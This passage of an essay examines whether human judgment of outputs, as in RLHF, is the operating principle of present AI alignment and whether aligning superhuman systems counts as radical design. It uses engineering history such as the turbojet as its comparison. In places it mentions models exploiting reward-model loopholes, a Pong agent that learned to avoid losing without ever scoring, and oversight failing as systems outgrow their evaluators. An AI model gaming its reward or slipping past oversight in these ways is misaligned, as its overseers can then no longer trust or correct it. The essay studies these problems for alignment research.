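# Human judgment of outputs as the operational principle of AI alignment, and whether it fails for superhuman systems

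## How models are trained on human judgment, and the argument to be tested

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. For the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents, much of that work relies on human judgment. Developers show people a model's outputs, record which ones they judge better, and train the model to produce more like those. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), depends on people being able to tell which output is better.

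AI systems already do some tasks better than any person, and their developers expect the number of such tasks to grow. For some of them, people may be unable to tell whether a result is good. Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering, distinguished normal design, where engineers use a known way of making a device work, from radical design, where they cannot or do not. In his terms, one version of the worry is that aligning superhuman systems is radical design, even if the systems keep their current form. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how the systems are trained.

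### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each point, training nudges the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how two models continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then continued like a badly scraped web page, with text about the governor of Florida, funding for faith-based organizations and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two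 terms in two sentences.

Post-training is all the training that follows a model's first pass over text. OpenAI set the pattern for it with InstructGPT, a reworked version of its base model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To close the gap, they trained the model in three steps.

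The team first hired about 40 contractors, picked by a screening test, to write demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from the contractors themselves and from OpenAI's customers. The team then trained GPT-3 on these answers to predict the next word, as before. The resulting model answers questions and is the starting point for the later steps.

Next, the contractors compared. For each of some 33,000 prompts they saw between four and nine outputs and ranked them. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yields many comparisons. The contractors had to guess what the writer of the prompt wanted, and to weigh truthfulness and possible harm as well. From the comparisons the team fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score r. The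 score has a precise meaning. For two outputs a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If a scores 1 point higher than b, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, so people should pick a in roughly 73 out of a hundred such comparisons. A lead of 3 points gives about 95%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the human demonstrations.

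Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make people's actual choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the winner 1 point higher and about 1.31 when it scores the winner 1 point lower, so training pushes the scores toward the order the person chose. The formula does not include which output is in fact better. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, therefore treat a reward model as a target for optimization and do not call it an accurate picture of human values.

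The choices are noisy even on ordinary prompts. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of people in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of people outside it with 69.6%. So the method does not require near-perfect judges.

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper, and here no person looks at the individual outputs. The model receives a prompt, writes an output and gets a score from the reward model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. InstructGPT went through this with 31,000 prompts. The training maximizes

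E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, y an output, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that output, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. E stands for the average over prompts and over the outputs that the model writes. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the constant β sets its weight. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model has become ten times as likely as at the start to write a certain answer. That answer then loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points, from its score.

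The penalty is there because the reward model is an imitation of the contractors, fitted to a limited set of outputs. A model that optimizes hard enough against it can find outputs that score well and that the contractors would have disliked. (In their main version Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of the original next-word training, to limit losses on standard language tests.)

The contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-size GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models' answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

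### Why judge, when one could demonstrate

The first step alone produces an assistant, so the two later steps need a reason. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give several in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Writing a formula for good behavior is hard, and systems trained on such formulas tend to exploit their loopholes. Training on demonstrations avoids the need for a formula, but a system that imitates people struggles to outperform them. Feedback is much easier to give and doesn't require being anywhere near the best at the task; for example, someone who could never write a decent eulogy can often pick the better of two.

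RLHF therefore relies on people's ability to judge work that they could not produce themselves. It can make a model more skilled than the people who train it, as long as they can still recognize better work. Even in 2022, they could not always do so. Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content.

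Post-training has grown a lot since then. Lambert now counts RLHF as one of several components, alongside training on verifiable rewards, which are scores computed by a program such as a test suite. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that an AI usually checks a model's actions against a written specification during the company's alignment training. An evaluator is whatever does the scoring, whether a person, a model or a program.

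### Superhuman on a task

A system is superhuman on a task if it does that task better than the best people do, so the same system can be superhuman on one task and very poor at another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) credits AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with an understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. AlphaFold cannot, however, draft a letter. Pachocki makes a similar point about language models, whose abilities do not line up with human ones. An AI has to surpass people on enough abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, he argues, but it may remain behind on others.

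The definition of "superhuman" is about how well a system performs a task, but RLHF depends on whether people can judge the result. A chess player who loses to a system can still see who won. The tasks that matter for the argument are therefore those beyond human evaluation, where people cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, given a stated amount of time and help. The comparison with "the best people" can also mislead, since the evaluators in an actual training run may be contractors working through a queue. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such systems would not be superhuman by this definition, but they would still perform well above most of the people a developer could hire to rank outputs.

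### The argument

In engineering, the operational principle of a device is how its parts work together to achieve its purpose. Michael Polanyi introduced the term, and Vincenti adopted it. The configuration of a device is its general shape and arrangement. A language model's configuration is, roughly, a large neural network that learns first from text and then goes through post-training.

1. A design is radical if its designers do not take over the operational principle, or do not take over the configuration, from existing practice.
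2. The operational principle of present alignment is human judgment of outputs.
3. Some tasks of superhuman systems are beyond human evaluation.
4. On those tasks the principle fails, and does not merely work less well.
5. The configuration of the models stays the same.

Conclusion: aligning such systems is radical design, through a change of principle alone.

Premise 1 comes from Vincenti. Premises 3 and 4 restate, more firmly, a worry that AI researchers have voiced for years. None of the researchers cited below uses Vincenti's vocabulary, and premises 2 and 5 are needed to apply it to their worry.

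The first four premises are enough to show that the design is radical. Premise 5 is needed only for the words "through a change of principle alone", which would have to be removed if the models changed their form as well. Like premise 3, the conclusion applies to superhuman systems only on tasks that people cannot judge.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Contractors who agree with one another 73% of the time are already imperfect judges, and the method works despite their errors. If harder tasks only made comparisons noisier, a developer might buy more of them and keep the same principle, which in Vincenti's terms would be normal design under worse conditions. The argument requires the stronger claim that on some tasks the comparisons no longer contain the information the reward model is meant to extract.

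### Who has said that human supervision will not suffice

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), signed by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, is the best-known statement of the argument, and it came from a company that had built its products on RLHF. It argues that current alignment techniques such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so the techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". These two steps correspond closely to premises 3 and 4. OpenAI called for scientific and technical breakthroughs, gave itself four years, and promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and let it take over much of the work. For tasks that people find hard to evaluate, it proposed using AI systems to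 help evaluate other AI systems, an approach known as scalable oversight.

In the same year, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divided RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They classed people's inability to evaluate performance on difficult tasks as fundamental, and expected it to be most severe with superhuman models. Of the statements here, this one is closest to the argument's conclusion, because it ties the failure of human judgment to the need for a different kind of method. They added that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp.

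Google DeepMind's version is more gradual. Shah and colleagues write that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult and gets harder as the gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed. For sufficiently powerful systems, their approach therefore "does not rely purely on human overseers" and also uses AI for oversight. This supports premise 3 fairly directly. It supports premise 4 less strongly, because a difficulty that grows with the gap could mean either that oversight breaks down or that it slowly gets worse.

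Leike later moved to Anthropic and returned to the subject in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from some time after November 2025. He describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce, and they rely on that ability to make training data and measure progress. Once models act in ways people do not understand, he expects that many current approaches will no longer work in the same way. He compares this to improving a score on a test that one can neither look at nor fully trust. The forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* attributes the difficulty to the loss of ground truth. Developers can find and fix a fault when a person can check a transcript and see whether something is wrong, but a smarter system's faults may be too subtle to catch.

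Models already write vast amounts of code, and Anthropic warns in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that if they came to write millions of lines too complicated for people to parse, it could become very difficult to tell whether they were acting as intended. Pachocki, writing in September 2026, instead sees the fundamental challenge as generalization, meaning whether a model that behaved well in training will carry its values into situations unlike any it encountered there. That problem would remain even if people could judge every output in training correctly.

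Leike also says he is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been. He thinks people need to build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) disputes that last claim, arguing that automated researchers may produce alignment solutions that rest on arguments people cannot evaluate, and that training will tend to leave behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch.

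## What an operational principle is, and when a design is radical

In *Rules of Rightness*, a 1954 lecture published in 2023, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi counts clocks, sewing machines, typewriters and jet engines as machines. He argues that to identify something as a machine, a person has to believe that it works, and therefore that it has a purpose. The machine's operational principle is an account of its parts and of how each part, by acting on the others, helps to achieve that purpose.

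In a pendulum clock, weights drive the gears. The pendulum controls their speed by releasing a catch, the escapement, at a steady rhythm, and the hands show the time. Anyone who understands this much knows how the clock works, even without knowing what metal the gears are made of or how tall the case is.

Polanyi compares an operational principle to a patent. The same machine can be built in many materials, shapes and sizes, so inventors who want a patent to cover all of them leave out every physical detail the machine could work without. If a clockmaker's patent specified brass gears, a competitor could avoid it by using steel. He also compares the principle to a rule of algebra, which holds whatever numbers replace the letters. It may take close study to recognize that two very different-looking machines share a principle.

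He wants principles stated at the highest possible level of abstraction, but his definition requires them to mention a device's parts. "It shows the time" is more abstract than the account of weights, pendulum and hands, and it fits a sundial just as well. But it mentions no parts, so it is a purpose and not a principle. This requirement matters because almost any two devices with the same purpose will seem to work the same way if described vaguely enough.

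A physical description of a machine is no substitute for its operational principle. Polanyi imagines someone who has an unknown machine and a complete physical and chemical map of it. From the map, this person could predict every state the machine might pass through, but could not tell proper operation from a disastrous breakdown. People can also use a principle long before they can explain the physics. Nightingale (2014), in *What is Technology*, points out that steam engines were widely used before thermodynamics existed. Doctors used xenon as a general anesthetic in the 1950s, when chemists still thought the gas was chemically inert.

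### Out of order, or unable to work

When a boiler bursts or a crankshaft snaps, people call it a failure because they know from the machine's operational principle what it was supposed to do. The principle does not explain why the boiler burst, so an engineer has to find the strain or corrosion that caused it. Polanyi sees the same division in reasoning, where logic accounts for a valid proof but a mistake in a proof has a psychological cause. He calls standards of this kind "rules of rightness". Phil Mullins, who retrieved copies of the lecture for publication, identifies this normative side of machines as what Polanyi felt was missing from his earlier lectures.

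A clock that has stopped because of a worn gear is out of order, but its principle is sound, and replacing the gear will fix it. Polanyi contrasts such cases with a wheel that the Marquis of Worcester described in 1663, which was supposed to turn forever as weights attached to its rim descended one after another. The wheel could never have worked, so it was never out of order. Over a full turn each weight returns to its starting height, so gravity adds no energy overall, while friction removes some. Better bearings would only let the wheel coast for longer. Polanyi rejects the machine without inspecting its parts, by showing that its alleged principle contradicts the conservation of energy.

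Many machines fall between the clock and the wheel, because they work under some conditions and not under others. In a suction pump, for example, a piston creates a partial vacuum at the top of a pipe, and atmospheric pressure pushes water up from the well to fill it. That pressure can hold up a column of water of height p/(ρg), where p is atmospheric pressure, ρ the density of water and g the acceleration due to gravity. The maximum height is therefore about 101,000 / (1,000 × 9.8), or 10.3 meters. If a pump fails to raise water 5 meters, its seals may be leaking, but no suction pump can raise water 12 meters, however good its seals are. To draw from a deeper well, people put the pump at the bottom and push the water up.

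### Normal and radical design

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, paired Polanyi's term "operational principle" with "normal configuration", the general shape and arrangement that engineers commonly agree best embodies a device's operational principle. An airplane's operational principle is that a fixed wing carries the weight while an engine supplies the forward motion. For much of the twentieth century, the normal configuration of a small airplane was an engine in front and a tail behind.

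*What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (Vincenti, 1990) builds on Edward Constant's history of the turbojet. Constant had adapted Thomas Kuhn's idea of normal science, the everyday research that takes an accepted theory for granted. He used "normal technology" to mean improving an accepted tradition or applying it under new or more stringent conditions. Vincenti calls design work within such a tradition "normal design". The engineer knows from the start how the device works and what its usual features are, and has good reason to expect that a device of this kind will do the job.

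Before the turbojet, for example, the designer of an aircraft engine took it for granted that the engine would burn gasoline in cylinders and drive pistons in a four-stroke cycle. Air-cooled cylinders would sit in a circle around the shaft, and liquid-cooled ones in straight rows. Even the type of valve was usually a given. The designer's job was to get more power out of the engine, or to reduce its weight and fuel consumption. Meher-Homji writes in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* that the power of piston aircraft engines rose from under 350 horsepower to over 3,500 between 1925 and 1945, at great cost and effort. He still classes this as normal technology, because there was no step change.

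In radical design, according to Vincenti, engineers mostly do not know what arrangement to give the device, and they may not know what would make it work at all. They have no earlier example to go by, so they cannot count on success. The goal is only to make something that works well enough to be worth developing further. Not knowing how to arrange a device is enough to make its design radical, even if the engineer knows how it works. Not knowing how it works takes the design even further from normal. A design is also radical when engineers know the established way but decide not to use it, because they give up the same assurance that the device will work.

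Vincenti warns that there is no sharp line between normal and radical design, because some designs fall at middle levels of novelty. He also denies that normal design is routine. It can involve a good deal of invention, and it changes as designers become more ambitious, though only incrementally. In doubtful cases, the label matters less than how much the designers could take for granted, which is often a matter of degree.

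### A narrower test

In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) calls a technology radically new if it achieves its purpose by a different base principle from the one used before. He describes a technology as having a purpose, a base principle, a set of components and an architecture (the way the components fit together). A change in any of these could in theory count as an invention, but Arthur chooses the base principle because the other three can change without making a technology radically new. Personal computers change their purposes all the time, their components fairly often and their architecture now and then, and they are still personal computers.

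Arthur defines a base principle as the idea of using some effect, or phenomenon, for a purpose. For example, air pressure would fall with altitude even if there were no people, and the idea of using this effect to measure altitude is a principle. In the 1930s people could detect approaching aircraft over the horizon by listening for them. Radar served the same purpose by picking up the echoes of radio pulses, which makes it radically new on this test. Arthur requires only that the principle be new to the purpose, and he finds that inventors usually borrow one from another device.

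Unlike Vincenti, Arthur does not count a new configuration as radical. Northrop's XB-35, a bomber that first flew in 1946, was almost all wing, with no separate fuselage and no ordinary tail. The wing carried the weight and the engines pushed, as in any other airplane, so by Arthur's test the XB-35 was a modification. Vincenti's test would make it radical, or close to it, because its designers had to work out how to keep a very large aircraft stable without a tail and could not learn this from the usual arrangement.

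The two tests can also give different results on whether the principle itself has changed. Arthur says a clock's base principle is to count the beats of some stable frequency, such as that of a pendulum, a quartz crystal or ammonia molecules. By that description, quartz watches and grandfather clocks have the same principle. Someone who follows Polanyi and lists the parts might agree if the list calls the pendulum "a regulator" and the weights "a source of energy". If the list names falling weights and an escapement, the quartz watch works on a different principle. Arthur admits there are gray areas, and that people can often debate whether a principle is really new to a purpose.

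### Lamps and steam engines

The fluorescent lamp is easy to classify as radically new by Arthur's test, because it produces light through a different effect from the incandescent lamp. In an incandescent lamp, an electric current heats a thin filament until it glows. In a fluorescent lamp, the current runs through mercury vapor at low pressure, the mercury atoms give off ultraviolet radiation, and a coating on the inside of the glass turns that radiation into visible light.

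The fluorescent lamp also required a different arrangement, with a tube in place of a bulb and an electrode at each end. The gas conducts better as more current passes through it, so the lamp would destroy itself without a ballast, an extra component that limits the current. The first engineers to work on the lamp could reuse very little of what they knew about filaments, and their design was also radical by Vincenti's definition. Engineers who later made slightly better fluorescent tubes were doing normal design, because by then both the principle and the configuration were common knowledge.

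James Watt's steam engine is harder to classify. In Thomas Newcomen's older engine, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston. A spray of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down. Each stroke chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel that was always cold, so the cylinder could stay hot. It used less than half as much fuel as an ordinary Newcomen engine.

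Arthur calls Watt's engine an improvement and not an invention, because it adds a new component, the separate condenser, but keeps the base principle of the earlier engine, in which condensing steam makes a vacuum. He cites it as proof that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention. But if an operational principle is an account of what each part does, as Polanyi defines it, then Watt arguably changed it. The cylinder had done two jobs, and Watt moved one of them to the condenser. His 1769 patent supports this reading, because it described the method as a set of principles, without a drawing of any engine. Rivals later fought the patent in court partly for that reason.

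By Vincenti's standard, Watt's condenser probably falls between normal and radical design. An engine builder of the 1770s could reuse the boiler, the piston and the rocking beam that worked the pump, and had good reason to expect an engine with these parts to run. But condensing the steam outside the cylinder without letting air leak in was a new problem. Whether Watt's engine counts as radical therefore depends on how much detail one uses to describe it, and neither Arthur nor Polanyi gives a rule for choosing the level of detail.

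### Why the propeller had to go

The turbojet is the case that Constant, Vincenti and Arthur all use. To see why anyone wanted one, it helps to start with what a propeller and a jet have in common. Both push an aircraft forward by pushing air backward. The thrust is

F = m(v₁ − v₀),

where m is the mass of air that passes through each second, v₀ the speed of the aircraft and v₁ the speed at which the air leaves. (This ignores the small mass of the fuel.) A propeller gives a lot of air a small push, and a jet gives less air a bigger one. Suppose an aircraft flies at 200 meters per second, or 720 kilometers an hour, and needs 10,000 newtons of thrust. A propeller could supply it by speeding up 500 kilograms of air a second by 20 meters per second, and a jet by speeding up 25 kilograms by 400.

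The jet wastes more energy because it leaves behind a stream of fast-moving air. In the ideal case, the share of the energy that goes into moving the aircraft is 2 / (1 + v₁/v₀). That is 95% for this propeller and 50% for this jet, so by this formula alone, there would be no reason to build jets.

The formula leaves out the speed of the propeller's tips. Each tip moves forward with the aircraft as it rotates, so its speed through the air is √(v₀² + (πnD)²), where n is turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. If a 3-meter propeller turns 25 times a second, its tips move at 256 meters per second when the aircraft flies at 100, and at 309 when it flies at 200. Sound travels at about 295 meters per second in the cold air 11 kilometers up, so those tip speeds are 87% and 105% of the speed of sound there.

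At low speeds engineers can treat air as incompressible. *Transonic Flow*, from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, explains that the resulting error, for example in estimates of drag, grows as an aircraft speeds up. The propeller's tips reach speeds where compression matters well before the rest of the airplane does. Close to the speed of sound, shock waves form on the blades, drag rises steeply, and the propeller turns less and less of the engine's power into thrust.

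Arthur recounts that in the 1920s, designers realized aircraft could go faster in the thin air at high altitude. But piston engines had trouble getting enough oxygen there, even with a supercharger to force air into them, and propellers had less air to push against.

Constant called this kind of situation a presumptive anomaly, by which he meant a scientific reason to expect that a technology that works now will fail, or work badly, under future conditions. He set out his model in a 1973 article in *Technology and Culture*, and at length in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). Kuhn used "anomaly" for something scientists observe that does not fit their theory, but in Constant's case nobody has observed anything wrong yet. A historian of the jet race, speaking in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wings & Things Guest Lecture Series*, likewise applies the term to the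 limit on how fast a propeller can move, and describes the problem as emerging in the mid-1930s.

Frank Whittle, a young officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, was already looking for an alternative to the propeller in 1929, when no aircraft had flown at 200 meters per second. Propellers worked well on the aircraft that used them, but Whittle had a theoretical argument about aircraft that did not yet exist.

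The argument was right, but the failure was less abrupt than the suction pump's. Piston-engined fighters went on getting faster and passed 700 kilometers an hour during the Second World War, but this took far more power. If air density and the aircraft's drag coefficient stay the same, the power needed to overcome drag grows with the cube of the speed. The tenfold increase in horsepower between 1925 and 1945 would therefore have multiplied speed by only about 2.15, the cube root of 10, even with a propeller that lost nothing at the tips. Better streamlining also contributed to the gain in speed. For an engineer, improving propellers made less and less sense over a range of speeds, with no single speed at which they stopped working.

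### The turbojet

Arthur describes Whittle's search for an engine that was light and efficient, made up for the thin air at high altitudes and, if possible, did without a propeller. Whittle considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine that drove a propeller, and a ducted fan run by a piston engine, all borrowed from other devices. Then he thought of replacing the piston engine in the last scheme with a turbine. Air would enter at the front, a compressor would squeeze it, burning fuel would heat it, and the hot gas would rush out at the back, on its way turning a turbine whose only function was to drive the compressor.

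Hans von Ohain, who worked on the same problem in Germany, saw why this avoids the trouble with propellers. Air inside a duct can slow down before it reaches any part that is sensitive to the speed of sound, whereas a propeller's exposed blades meet the air at the aircraft's flight speed.

The gas turbine itself was an old idea. Meher-Homji describes a 1791 patent by an Englishman, John Barber, for a machine with a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. There is no record that anyone built it, and it probably could not have kept itself running, because its compressor needed so much power. As a rough illustration, suppose that with perfect parts the turbine would deliver 200 units of work for every 100 that the compressor needs. If both are only 65% efficient, the turbine delivers 130 and the compressor needs 154 (100/0.65), so the engine stops. If both are 80% efficient, the turbine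 delivers 160 and the compressor needs 125, which leaves 35 units for thrust.

These percentages are close to the historical ones. According to Meher-Homji, Whittle had to raise the efficiency of compressors from 65% to 80%. He also had to compress air to four times its original pressure, rather than the usual two and a half times, and burn fuel ten times as intensely as the best boilers did. In early tests the combustion chambers overheated and warped, and soot clogged the tubes that vaporized the fuel. But no law of nature stood in the way, and engineers could work on the missing 15 percentage points. It would therefore have been a mistake to put gas turbines in the same class as the Marquis of Worcester's wheel based only on their record before Whittle.

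The turbojet is radical by both tests. It meets Vincenti's because its designers could take very little for granted compared with the designers of piston engines. It meets Arthur's because it replaced the piston and propeller with a new base principle, in which a gas turbine drives a constant flow of air to give thrust.

Jet engines and piston engines with propellers differ in what almost all their parts do, even though both produce thrust by the same effect. Arthur names the effect behind the jet engine as the forward reaction to a mass thrown backward, and a propeller uses it too. Someone could object that nothing fundamental had changed, but an engineer learns as little about the machine from "throw air backward" as about a clock from "show the time". In the piston engine, separate explosions drive pistons, which turn a shaft, which turns a propeller. In the jet engine, fuel burns continuously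 in a moving stream of air, and the stream itself provides the thrust.

Meher-Homji thinks outsiders typically begin radical technologies, and notes that no major engine manufacturer started the work on turbojets in Britain or Germany. Historians have since revised this story, and Eric Schatzberg describes the argument of Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II* as a major revision. But whether the design was radical depends on the engine and on what its makers already knew, not on who deserves the credit.

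The new principle also did not eliminate the old one. By the same formula, the jet's efficiency falls from 50% at 200 meters per second to 29% at 100, if the air leaves the engine just as fast. Many slower aircraft still have propellers, often driven by gas turbines.

### Four cases

A designer can keep or change the principle and keep or change the configuration, which makes four combinations. In the table, the classifications of piston engines and the turbojet follow Vincenti and Arthur. The other classifications apply their definitions to new examples.

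| | Configuration kept | Configuration changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle kept** | Piston aircraft engines, 1925–1945. Normal for Vincenti, an improvement for Arthur. | The flying wing. Radical for Vincenti, an improvement for Arthur. |
| **Principle changed** | The induction cooktop. Radical for both. | The turbojet and the first fluorescent lamps. Radical for both. |

Whether a design is radical always depends on which device one is classifying because, as Arthur points out, the components of a technology are themselves technologies with their own principles.

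Good examples of a new principle in an old configuration are hard to find. Vincenti (1995), in *The Technical Shaping of Technology*, uses the lighting system that Thomas Edison developed between 1877 and 1882 to argue that a basic choice often leaves engineers little or no freedom in what follows. A 100-watt lamp could run on 10 volts and draw 10 amperes, or run on 100 volts and draw 1. The heat lost in the supply wires grows with the square of the current, so the first lamp wastes a hundred times as much energy in the same wires. Thicker copper would reduce the loss but costs more. The second lamp needs a filament with a resistance of 100 ohms instead of 1, so its filament must be long and thin. If a principle shapes the arrangement of the parts in this way, a new principle will usually need a new arrangement, which is why examples of one in an old arrangement are rare.

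Modern LED bulbs are arranged differently inside from incandescent lamps, although many have the same glass bulb and screw base. Some have yellow strips that resemble filaments, but these are rows of tiny semiconductor lights, and a circuit in the base converts the current for them. Manufacturers kept the outward shape because people already owned the sockets.

The induction cooktop comes closer. In an ordinary electric cooktop with a glass surface, current heats a coil beneath the glass, the coil heats the glass, and the glass heats the pan. An induction cooktop does the same job and also has a coil under a sheet of glass. But a rapidly alternating current in its coil creates a magnetic field, which sets up currents in the base of the pan, and those currents heat the pan directly. Engineers kept the general arrangement and changed how it works, though even here they did not keep every part,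 because they had to develop new electronics to drive the coil.

A cook who doesn't know about the change will misjudge the new induction cooktop. An aluminum pan that worked well on the old cooktop may hardly warm up, though neither the pan nor the new cooktop is broken. The glass will also stay cold if someone turns the cooktop on with no pan in place, which is normal for an induction cooktop but would be a fault in an ordinary electric one.

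## Whether human judgment is the operational principle of present alignment

Engineers can tell that an induction cooktop has a new operational principle because they agree on how ordinary cooktops work. There is no such agreement about how alignment works. According to Premise 2 of the argument, present alignment works through human judgment of outputs. RLHF is the obvious supporting example, but it is now only one part of post-training, and it includes a long stage in which no person looks at what the model writes.

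### Recognizing what one cannot produce or specify

What Arthur calls a base principle can use any reliable effect, including non-physical ones from logic, organization or human behavior. Arthur does not discuss RLHF, but his definition fits it if the effect is people's ability to recognize a good output that they could neither produce nor specify. The base principle is then the idea of using this ability to shape what a model does.

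In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a way to train systems on tasks that call for human judgment. It is hard to write a formula for a clean table or a scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and it is also hard to demonstrate these tasks if the robot's body is very unlike a human one.

In one experiment, researchers trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. They watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on the predictions. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip backward, land upright and do it again.

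The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their simulated worlds. For the study's video games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage. The computing cost about $25.

People had to keep judging as the behavior changed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. The early comparisons had captured only part of the goal. Human judgments therefore seem to regulate training throughout, rather than only start it.

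InstructGPT brought the method to a general-purpose language model in 2022. The contractors preferred it to GPT-3, but that doesn't isolate the effect of their comparisons, because InstructGPT had also learned from human demonstrations. For a better test, Ouyang and colleagues trained a full-size model on demonstrations alone. That model was still an assistant, but the contractors, whose approval it was meant to win, preferred InstructGPT's outputs 73% of the time.

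### Three jobs for human judgment

People can do three jobs in making an aligned model. They can provide the training signal by scoring or comparing outputs, write the standard that defines a good output, and accept or reject the finished model.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked the outputs, OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the contractors' ratings were the main measure of success. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluation they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general.

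Only two of the jobs involve judging outputs. People who write rules for a model are not judging its outputs, just as people who write traffic rules are not judging anyone's driving. If developers asked people only to write rules instead of comparing outputs, human judgment would still matter a great deal, but premise 2 as it stands would be false.

There are at least four rival accounts of how alignment works. A good way to test each is to ask what would fail if people stopped doing one of these jobs.

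### Any competent evaluator

Perhaps the operational principle is optimization against any competent evaluator, and people are just one kind. The best evidence comes from the same 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues repeated many of their training runs with a program in place of the people and left the rest of the method unchanged. The program, which they called a synthetic oracle, had access to the task's true score and always chose the clip that scored higher.

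On the simulated robot tasks, a human comparison was usually between half as useful as one from the oracle and equally useful. On most of the video games, human feedback worked about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse. The method allowed for some mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person had picked at random.

People and the oracle were good at different things. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores. People rewarded any progress toward passing, and the agent they trained outperformed one trained directly on the score. But in Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. The researchers also had to drop a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces in a robot's joints, because a person watching a video can't see them.

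These experiments show that the rest of the training process works much the same whether a human or an oracle does the judging, but they do not show where to find a judge. The oracle could replace human comparisons in tasks such as Pong because a programmer had already written a score for each game and robot task. Nobody had written a score for the backflip, so the researchers had to judge it themselves, and Hopper could not have learned it without their comparisons.

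The oracle's competence also depended on a human decision. It evaluated Pong well because the researchers accepted the game's score as a measure of what they wanted. The same kind of program using Hopper's original score would have evaluated backflips poorly, because that score had nothing to do with backflips.

### Drawing out what the model already learned

A second rival view is that most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, its initial training on text. Llama 3.1, for example, learned who was president in 2006 before any post-training. On this view, a base model can already behave like a good assistant, among many other things, and post-training merely elicits that behavior.

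Researchers call a strong version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that a model acquires its knowledge during pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which formats to use.

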